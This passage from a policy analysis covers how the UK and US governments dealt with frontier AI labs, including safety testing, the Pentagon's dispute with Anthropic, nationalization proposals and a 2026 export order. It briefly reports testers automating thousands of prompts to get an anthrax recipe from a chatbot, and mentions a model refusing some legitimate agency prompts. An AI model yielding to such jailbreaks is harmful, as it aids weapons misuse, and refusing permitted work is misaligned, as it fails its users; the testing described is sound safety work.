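In office he talked about public control in more modest terms. He told the Lords that the taskforce's core objective was "state capacity", by which he meant having people in government who understood the technology well enough to steer it. He also said that a closed model, which a company keeps on its own computers, gives a government "something closer to an off switch" than an open one that anybody can copy. That is true, but the company controls the switch, and his taskforce had no power to make any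 company shut a model down. He asked whether officials should feed sensitive taxpayer data into an American company's model or one that the British government controls. He never proposed taking over a lab or blocking a release, either in his evidence or in his progress reports.

He may have changed his mind about how much the state should do, but his job is a simpler explanation. He was the unpaid, part-time chair of a small team that depended on the labs' goodwill, in a government that favored light regulation. He may also have thought that expertise had to come first, because officials who can't assess a model can't sensibly regulate it, let alone run the company that made it. In his first progress report, he praised the taskforce director's "'General Groves' energy", a small hint that he still had in mind the Manhattan Project, which Groves ran as an army officer.

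Jade Leung joined the taskforce in October 2023 from OpenAI, where she had led work on AGI governance. In 2019 she had forecast that the American state would regain some influence over AI companies. The taskforce's second progress report recommended her doctoral thesis. She joined after the taskforce had begun and had turned toward testing, so she can't have been responsible for either. By May 2024 she was chief technology officer, according to the AI Safety Institute (2024). She later told TIME that a body representing the public should make the pivotal decisions about AI, and that there weren't really any legitimate candidates apart from governments.

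She and the institute's director wrote in November 2024 that testing gave governments "an empirical basis to decide if, when, and how to intervene". This supports the idea that they saw testing as preparation for stronger measures, although a government could also decide from the results to do nothing.

A third forecaster, Paul Christiano, had a smaller role as a member of the taskforce's advisory board. In 2014, he had discussed the confiscation of an AI firm's assets. The director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, was also on the board.

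These appointments make it less plausible that Britain showed restraint because nobody close to the government had thought about a state takeover. A better explanation is that two of the three leading labs were American and the third belonged to Google. The appointments do not show that ministers were considering nationalization, because Sunak needed people who understood frontier AI, and in 2023 many of them had also written about its politics.

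### From safety to security

Sunak lost the July 2024 general election. The Labour Party had promised "binding regulation" of the few companies developing the most powerful models, but by January 2025 its government had not put a bill before Parliament. In February it renamed the body the AI Security Institute. Fortune (2025) reported that Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, called the changes "the logical next step" and said they would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy". Earlier that week, US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

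The institute kept growing under its new name. By May 2026 it had about 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million that year. Hogarth was still chair. He had sold his stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest when he took the job. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and by May 2026 it was heading for a valuation of $900 billion.

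The institute's staff had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested. In one session, a chatbot refused to give testers instructions for making anthrax, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. They reported such faults to the company, which tried to fix them and told the testers what it had done. Labs therefore get expert testing at public expense, which gives them a reason to cooperate even when no law requires it.

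When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. It published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. This was much better access than the taskforce had in 2023, but the labs still did not tell the institute's researchers how they had trained their best models. The institute also kept much of its research private, so outsiders often couldn't tell whether a lab had acted on a warning.

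### Can the institute compel a lab to do anything?

As of mid-November 2026, the AI Security Institute had no statutory power to get access to models and no power to restrict or halt their release. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed both among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18. The committee warned that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee early access, or action when the institute and a company disagreed about a model's safety. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute's access to unreleased models had been "under threat".

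Relying on goodwill also affects how the institute behaves. Irving told TIME that it wanted to preserve its relationships with the labs, and that this was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". Testers who may need a company's help again have a reason not to embarrass it. No evidence has come out that they softened a finding for this reason, but so many results are unpublished that it would be hard to detect.

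In October 2026 the government proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it compel AI labs. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require developers to test their own models, and that companies that did not comply could face sanctions. A foreign developer could fall under the bill as a critical supplier if, for example, a British energy company used its model. Britain would go beyond visibility by consent for the first time, because inspections would be compulsory and testing would be a condition imposed on developers. The amendment would not let ministers tell a lab what to build.

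Smith opposes the plan because Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. If a lab finds British demands too burdensome, it can release its next model there late or not at all. The government would then have to decide how much access to new models it was willing to give up to enforce its rules.

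## How did defense and intelligence agencies deal with the labs?

American defense and intelligence agencies had far more money and legal power than Britain's taskforce, but in 2023 they too mainly sought the frontier labs' voluntary cooperation. They asked the labs to help with a contest, offered them security advice and looked into buying their products. Less than three years later, the Pentagon relied on one lab's model for classified work and threatened to compel the lab when it refused to allow two uses of the model.

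### The contacts of 2023

An agency could buy a lab's products as a customer, work with it on a shared project as a partner, help it do something better as an adviser, or check its work as an overseer with the power to act on the results.

On August 9, 2023, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest to build systems that find and fix software flaws automatically. The prizes came to $18.5 million, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF to Support DARPA on New AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (2023). DARPA acted as a partner to Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which, according to DARPA (2023), would make their technology and expertise available to the competing teams.

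The next day the Pentagon announced Task Force Lima to work out where the military could use generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) and where this was too risky. This made the Pentagon a cautious prospective customer. In November, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks said officials had found more than 180 possible uses, but that most commercial language models were not yet mature enough to meet the department's ethical principles for AI.

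More than 2,200 people tried to find flaws in eight language models at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas in August 2023. The White House had announced in May that leading labs would take part, and it backed the event as a partner. Outside groups ran the event, and the labs decided what to do about the flaws.

On September 28, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) announced an AI Security Center. The NSA spies on foreign communications and also protects sensitive American networks. The center was part of its protective work and was supposed to advise companies on how to stop foreign spies from stealing or sabotaging their models. Bostrom had forecast that intelligence agencies would monitor the leading projects. As an adviser, the NSA could learn about a lab, but only what the lab chose to reveal. No public evidence shows that the NSA was also watching the labs in secret.

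Government work with the labs on biological and nuclear weapons had barely begun in 2023. Anthropic spent more than 150 hours that year with biosecurity experts, mainly private specialists, testing whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. Labs have more difficulty testing for nuclear risks because much of the information needed to judge a model's answers is secret. Biden's October order told the Department of Energy, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, to develop tests for nuclear, biological and other threats. The department's nuclear security agency began testing Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. It worked as Anthropic's partner, supplying the secret knowledge while Anthropic supplied the model.

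The October 2023 order also called for a national security memorandum on AI within 270 days. Biden signed the memorandum in October 2024, about three months late. It told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models faster, which made them customers of the labs. It also gave the NSA a role in testing models for cyber risks and the Department of Energy a role in testing them for nuclear risks. Of all these programs, the tests came closest to oversight, but labs could decline them.

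| Contact | Agency's role | What the labs provided |
|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge, August 2023 | Partner | Technology and expertise for the competitors |
| Task Force Lima, August 2023 | Prospective customer | Nothing they did not already sell |
| DEF CON testing, August 2023 | Partner | Models for the public to attack |
| NSA AI Security Center, September 2023 | Adviser | Whatever they chose to share about their security |
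| Nuclear and biological testing, ordered October 2023 | Partner | Access to models, from 2024 |
| National security memorandum, signed October 2024 | Customer, and overseer by consent | Products, and models for voluntary tests |

### Controlling the chips

The US government did use compulsion in October 2023, but on companies that sold chips. A year earlier, the Commerce Department had restricted sales to China of AI chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used in frontier training, responded by designing the A800 and H800, which had slower connections between chips, for Chinese customers.

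On October 17 the department closed this gap by dropping the test of connection speed. The new rule scored a chip by multiplying its operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. Chips designed for data centers needed a license if they scored 4,800 or more. An H800 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score was

990 × 16 = 15,840,

more than three times the threshold. The A800, at 312 trillion, scored 4,992 and only just crossed it. A second test, of computing power relative to chip area, made it harder to get around the limit by combining many smaller chips. The department also extended the license requirement to more than 40 other countries, partly because buyers there might pass chips on to China.

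For Nvidia, the rule was a condition, the second level of control, because officials could forbid a sale. OpenAI and Anthropic could still buy or rent the same chips in the United States, and if anything they gained, because their Chinese rivals could no longer buy them. The rule affected the labs directly only if they or their cloud providers wanted to install such chips in a restricted country. It did not cover model weights or stop Chinese companies from renting chips through the cloud.

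Export controls give officials some of the knowledge they would need to allocate chips among American companies under the Defense Production Act, such as which chips matter and who buys them. But in 2023 nobody needed permission to buy an AI chip for use in the United States.

### What the labs' own rules said about military use

In 2023 the labs restricted how the military could use their AI. OpenAI's usage policy banned weapons development and "military and warfare". The terms for Meta's Llama 2 model, released that July, also banned military uses and espionage. In 2018, after the protests over Project Maven, Google had promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It said it would still work with the military in other areas.

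The labs soon loosened these rules. OpenAI removed "military and warfare" in January 2024 but kept its ban on using its products to develop weapons. It said that it was already working with DARPA on cybersecurity and that the old wording had left unclear whether such work was allowed. In June 2024, Anthropic made exceptions that let selected government agencies use Claude for tasks such as analyzing foreign intelligence. Meta made an exception for American national security agencies in November 2024, and Google dropped its promise on weapons and surveillance in February 2025.

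No agency is known to have ordered any of these changes. The labs wanted government customers, and competition with China had made military work easier to justify.

### Claude on classified networks

Much of what is publicly known about the military's use of Claude comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In it, Judge Rita Lin set out facts that neither side disputed. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That summer, OpenAI, Google and xAI also won agreements worth up to $200 million each.

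The military also used Claude through contractors. Palantir built it into the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven.

By January 2026, Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically, because it couldn't see what the military typed into Claude and couldn't alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it.

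### The two refused uses

In fall 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for military staff. It told Anthropic to replace its restrictions on Claude's use with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allowed forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. His argument about reliability resembled the one Hicks made in 2023, when the Pentagon itself thought commercial models were too immature.

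The Pentagon's main objection was that a supplier should not decide which lawful military operations its product could support. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested that officials call them for permission if they needed an exception. A military that depends on a product has good reason to worry about having to call the manufacturer during an operation. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing media reports in the court record, identifies the operation as the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

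On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the government and the Pentagon's partners. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the government needed it.

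Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave those that relied on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and said no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The Pentagon formalized the designation on March 3 and ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. It never issued an order under the Defense Production Act.

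Michael continued to negotiate throughout. In a memo on March 2, he described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security. Two days later, he emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had used two separate laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
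|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| First ruling | Judge blocked the designation on March 26, 2026 | Judges refused to pause the designation on April 8, 2026 |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

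In California, Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk and that Hegseth had no authority to make contractors boycott it. She saw Michael's email as further evidence that the security rationale was a pretext. But she accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's directive had violated the separation of powers.

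The appeals court in Washington reached a different result under the broader 2018 law. Its majority held that the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic had bad intentions. Anthropic could in effect deny the Pentagon functions it wanted, because the company shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version and the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. The judges also thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

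The majority's point about new versions is hard to dismiss, because Anthropic's inability to switch off an installed model does not show how its next model will behave. But the point is weaker as a reason to call Anthropic a special danger, since every lab shapes its models through training and the Pentagon tests each new version of Claude before using it. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other models whose inner workings are hard to inspect. In Washington, Judge Karen Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach" during oral argument, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She later wrote in her dissent that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces limits on its product.

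On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

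Meanwhile, the Pentagon replaced Claude with other companies' models. Michael told reporters that it had moved about 90% of its classified work by September 10 (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven's users now had models from OpenAI and xAI. In October, Palantir's technology chief said of Anthropic's AI, "It's already been replaced" (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Neither court has suggested that the Pentagon would have to buy from Anthropic again, even if the company wins its remaining case.

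### How close did this come to direction?

The order Hegseth threatened would have been direction, the third level of control, because it would have forced a lab to serve a customer on terms the lab had refused. None of the government's dealings with the labs in 2023 had reached that level.

Anthropic would have had a decent argument against such an order. The regulations for priority orders generally let a company reject an order if the buyer will not accept its usual terms of sale, and Anthropic could have said that its two prohibitions were such terms. The government could have replied that it may set aside terms that obstruct national defense. No court has ruled on this question for an AI model.

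It was also unclear how much Anthropic would have had to do to comply. Deleting two contract clauses takes no engineering, but a model can still refuse requests because of its training. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. If Claude had refused to select targets, an order to supply it "without restrictions" might have required Anthropic to retrain it, in which case the Pentagon would have been deciding what the lab built as well as whom it served.

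Some of the government's actions were ordinary customer behavior. Any customer may stop buying a product whose terms it dislikes, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic was different, because a customer can't normally forbid other companies to trade with a supplier. On the four-level scale, the ban was a condition on the contractors. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

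Hegseth did seem to be giving Anthropic an order when he declared in his announcement that it "will continue to provide" its services for up to six months. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. Anthropic had already offered to help, so the episode did not show whether the government could have enforced this.

The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act but did not, most likely because it had other suppliers. Hegseth told Amodei so at their meeting, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Michael later said the military had made a mistake by relying on a single model. Competition between labs gave the Pentagon most of what it would have gotten from an order under the act, without a legal fight.

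The appeals court's ruling, if it stands, gives the Pentagon more leverage over those other suppliers. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Leung's historical cases suggest that this pressure, though strong, only works on a lab that wants defense work or customers who do it. A lab that earns most of its money from private companies can refuse, as Anthropic did.

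Switching suppliers is harder when one lab has something the others lack. In April 2026, a month after calling Anthropic a threat, the government was discussing Anthropic's new Mythos model with the company, and news reports said that the NSA had begun to use it. In June, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) described agencies as clamoring for new AI tools without guidance from the White House. Later that month, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If agencies came to need a model that no rival could match, and its maker refused to supply it on their terms, the government would have a much stronger reason to issue the order it only threatened in February.

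## Did any government try to own, halt or run an AI lab?

No government is known to have taken over a frontier AI lab, and neither the United States nor Britain is known to own shares in one. In 2023 an Italian regulator's order led OpenAI to block ChatGPT in Italy for a few weeks. In 2026 a US Commerce Department order led Anthropic to disable its newest models for everyone, also for a few weeks. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with an order that same year but then found other suppliers.

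### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It acted under the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. Article 58 lets a national authority limit or ban a company's use of personal data, temporarily or permanently. OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time, so the Garante did not have to leave the case to another country's regulator.

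The Garante said that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting huge amounts of personal data to train its models and had not told people about it. It also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about people and that nothing kept young children from using it. Ten days earlier, a bug had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations and a few subscribers' payment details.

Italy's order restricted the processing of Italians' data. OpenAI could not run a chatbot there without processing what people typed into it, so it blocked access from the country. Ignoring the order could have led to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was higher.

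On April 11 the Garante listed what OpenAI had to do by the end of the month to get the order lifted:

- explain to the public how it used personal data in training;
- let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to this use and have false information about them corrected or erased;
- stop claiming that a contract with its users justified the training, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead;
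- ask users their age. A proper age-verification system could wait until September.

OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy on April 28, 2023, four weeks after blocking it there. The company had added notices, forms and an age check, but did not have to retrain or delete a model. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and OpenAI said it would appeal.

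Italy's block on ChatGPT was probably the harshest action any government took against a frontier lab in 2023. It counts as a condition on the four-level scale, but it was imposed by an independent privacy authority with no interest in who built the most powerful AI. Matteo Salvini, Italy's deputy prime minister, called the block disproportionate.

Broader rules followed elsewhere. From August 2023, China required companies offering generative AI to the public to control its output and, if the service could sway public opinion, to undergo a security assessment. In December, EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and, for the most powerful ones, to assess and reduce serious risks.

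### The consumer-protection inquiry into OpenAI

In July 2023 The Washington Post published a 20-page demand for information that the Federal Trade Commission had sent to OpenAI. The agency wanted to know whether the company had broken consumer-protection law by handling data carelessly or harming people's reputations with false statements. It asked about OpenAI's training methods, the complaints the company had received, and the March bug.

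OpenAI was required to answer the FTC's inquiry, so the government could get information from the company without its consent three months before Biden's executive order. Such an inquiry can lead to an order to delete algorithms. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition algorithms it had developed with customers' photos. The same remedy against OpenAI could have destroyed its main product, but the FTC brought no case against OpenAI in 2023, and nothing suggests that it was considering such a remedy.

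### Five days without Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to the non-profit that controlled the company and had the legal right to fire him. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no vote and learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

The board appointed two interim chief executives in three days. On Monday, Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. By Tuesday night, Altman was set to return as chief executive, and all but one of the directors who had fired him were leaving the board.

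Two weeks after the Bletchley summit, OpenAI, a leading lab, had nobody clearly in charge. A government that saw it as a strategic asset would have had a reason to step in and a fairly easy opportunity to do so. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, and California, where it operated, both had legal authority over its non-profit. No government is publicly known to have tried to influence the outcome. Officials may have made private calls, but directors and executives have since described a fight between the board, the staff and the investors.

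In December, Britain's competition authority asked whether Microsoft's role in the affair meant that it now controlled OpenAI. It concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had influence but not control, and closed the case. When OpenAI reorganized as a for-profit public benefit corporation in October 2025, the two attorneys general let the plan go ahead on conditions, including that the non-profit keep control. According to Fortune (2026), the non-profit holds a special class of stock that gives it nearly complete power over who sits on the board and sole authority over "safety and security decisions".

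The crisis also shows that a government that seized a lab might struggle to keep its staff. OpenAI's board had full legal control and lost it in five days because the staff would not work for it. The Defense Production Act would not let officials make anyone stay. But OpenAI's staff had a job offer from Microsoft, and employees would have fewer places to go if a government took over every leading lab at once.

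### Proposals to pause, pool or nationalize AI

Several people in 2023 wanted governments to halt or own frontier AI. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking labs to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk. No lab announced a pause in response, and no government imposed one.

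Proposals for public ownership differed mainly in what would happen to the private labs:

| Proposal | What the public would own | What would happen to private labs |
|---|---|---|
| LAION, a German open-source AI group, March 2023 | An international computing center with about 100,000 AI chips, modeled on the physics laboratory CERN | They would face an open competitor |
| Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, in essays during 2023 | A "public option": models built by government for public use | They would face a public competitor |
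| Charles Jennings, August 2023 | Advanced AI itself | The government would nationalize their work |
| "MAGIC", by Jason Hausenloy and two co-authors, October 2023 | A single international lab for the most advanced AI | They could not do such work at all |

Jennings, who had run an AI company, published an essay in Politico titled *There's Only One Way to Control AI: Nationalization*. It is the clearest call from 2023 for what Bostrom had forecast. But Jennings was a private citizen trying to persuade security officials, who Bostrom expected would want nationalization themselves. Nobody in the Biden administration is known to have taken up the idea.

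The milder proposals made slightly more progress. In January 2024, the US government opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource to give academics access to computing power, data and models. A federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion on the resource over six years. The pilot was far smaller, and this public alternative to the private labs depended partly on contributions from companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

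In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, though the plan relied on long-term contracts with private companies. A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which the White House likened to the Manhattan Project. AGI was not the mission's stated goal, and it put the Energy Department in charge of an AI platform for scientific research, with the frontier labs as partners.

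### How Washington became a shareholder

The US government returned to public ownership in August 2025, when it bought 433 million shares in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion (Klaassen, 2026, *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*). The purchase gave it 9.9% of the company and made it the largest shareholder. Much of the money came from grants it had already promised Intel under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support chipmaking.

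Two weeks before the deal, Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign, so the company was negotiating under pressure. Even so, the government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

The government had already taken a "golden share" in U.S. Steel as a condition for letting a Japanese company buy the steelmaker, according to Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*. By July 2026 the administration had put about $26.7 billion into 30 equity or similar deals, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026). By November, Klaassen counted 40 companies.

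### Trump's "partnership" with the AI labs

OpenAI was the first to suggest that the government become a part-owner of AI labs. Altman pitched the idea to Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*, and raised it again with officials in the spring of 2026. The discussions centered on companies voluntarily giving the government shares, with the returns perhaps going to households as a dividend. Anthropic was not discussing giving the government shares, a person familiar with the matter said.

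On June 5, 2026, Trump told reporters that such stakes would make the public partners in the AI revolution and "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). Five days later he said he would soon invite 12 or 15 executives to discuss "giving back something to the public", according to a New York Times report quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026).

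OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake became public in July. At the company's March valuation of $852 billion, the stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion, more than one and a half times what Washington had invested in all its other deals combined. A source told Axios that the talks were still "very preliminary". Axios also noted that a deal with AI labs would probably need a new act of Congress, whereas the CHIPS Act had provided a basis for the Intel deal. Tom's Hardware noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had shown no sign of joining in.

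The motives for the 5% plan were mostly money and popularity. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public while many Americans feared for their jobs, and a dividend might have calmed some of their anger. An investor in both companies told Axios that the offer looked like a way to win favor with the administration. No one publicly argued for the plan on the grounds that superintelligence was too dangerous to leave in private hands.

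### Calls for half, or all, of the labs

Senator Bernie Sanders sought public control of large AI companies as well as money from them. The bill he introduced on June 18, 2026, would impose a one-time 50% tax on their stock, payable in shares. It would apply to those with annual sales above $200 million, according to Roll Call (2026). According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a seven-member commission would vote the shares to block harmful decisions and push for better ones. The president would nominate the members from a list drawn up by Congress. Companies with other large businesses, such as Google, would have to split off their AI work.

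Since owners could not refuse, this would be seizure by the definitions used here. It is less certain that the commission would gain control, because exactly half the votes can block a proposal but can't pass one if all the other shareholders oppose it. At OpenAI, the non-profit chooses the board through its special stock, so half of the ordinary shares might not give the commission any say in who sits on the board unless the law overrode that arrangement.

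The bill would also face a constitutional challenge. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, cites the law professor Ilya Somin's argument that forcing companies to hand over half their stock would probably violate the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking property without fair payment. Sanders calls it a tax, presumably in part to meet this objection, because the government does not have to compensate for taxes. Roll Call judged in June that the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

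Support for the idea crossed party lines. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, also wanted to make the companies give up 50%, and dismissed smaller stakes as "tip money". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, replied to Sanders that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could end in Chinese-style social control.

Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed a public option in 2023 and later called for fully nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic, but only if investors gave up on the companies. Executives and investors would get no payout, and researchers would earn something like civil-service salaries. This would rescue failed firms, which is nearly the opposite of Christiano's scenario, in which a firm loses its assets because it has become too successful. In May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, so the condition for nationalization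 was far from being met.

### "Potential nationalization" in a draft bill

The Cairo Review quotes a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence. The same phrase had appeared in a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. Under that bill, the Energy Department would test advanced models and prepare options for Congress, including nationalization, in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise.

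The Cairo Review describes the Blackburn draft as an early sign of contingency planning, which seems right. A law like this would direct officials to consider nationalization but give them no power to carry it out. Still, the draft put something close to Bostrom's trigger condition into legislative language, which no proposal for public dividends had done.

### Does any state own part of a frontier lab?

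None of the labs is known to have sold or given shares to the US or British government. According to Fortune, Microsoft owned roughly 27% of OpenAI in May 2026, the non-profit owned roughly 26%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

But some of those other investors belong to foreign states. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi's government, bought into OpenAI in 2024. The sovereign wealth funds of Qatar and Singapore invested in Anthropic in 2025. In 2023, France's public investment bank joined the first funding round of Mistral, a Paris start-up that was then some way behind the frontier. These stakes were all small, and the companies sold them willingly to raise money. People don't generally describe Qatar's investment as a partial nationalization of Anthropic, which is a good reason not to make too much of a 5% American stake either.

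### The order against Fable 5

Washington's strongest action against a frontier lab's product did not involve taking shares in the lab. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards to keep people from using Mythos's advanced hacking abilities. The government had tested Fable beforehand and approved its release, according to a person close to the company cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

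Three days later, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could access either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, much as OpenAI had done with ChatGPT in Italy.

Officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards and feared that foreign military intelligence services might use the models. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method worked only in narrow cases and that other public models could also find anything it revealed. The company argued that if one such flaw justified a recall, no lab could release a new model. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to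 lift the restrictions.

The order also had some support. Critics quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic itself had advertised Mythos as too dangerous for general release. Outsiders can't tell who was right about the danger, because the letter gave no details and the government has published no evidence.

### Was the order lawful?

Lutnick relied on two export-control provisions. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains both:

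- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. According to an expert cited by Reuters, the department had never used this power before.
- An export regulation lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

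The main legal doubt is whether anyone had exported anything. Users of Fable sent questions to computers that Anthropic controlled, and the model stayed on those computers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. The second provision is also a poor basis for the order, because it concerns military intelligence in particular countries, while the order also covered a Canadian accountant. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

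Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). One department could therefore send a letter and remove from the market a product used by hundreds of millions of people, at least until a court overruled it.

### Eighteen days

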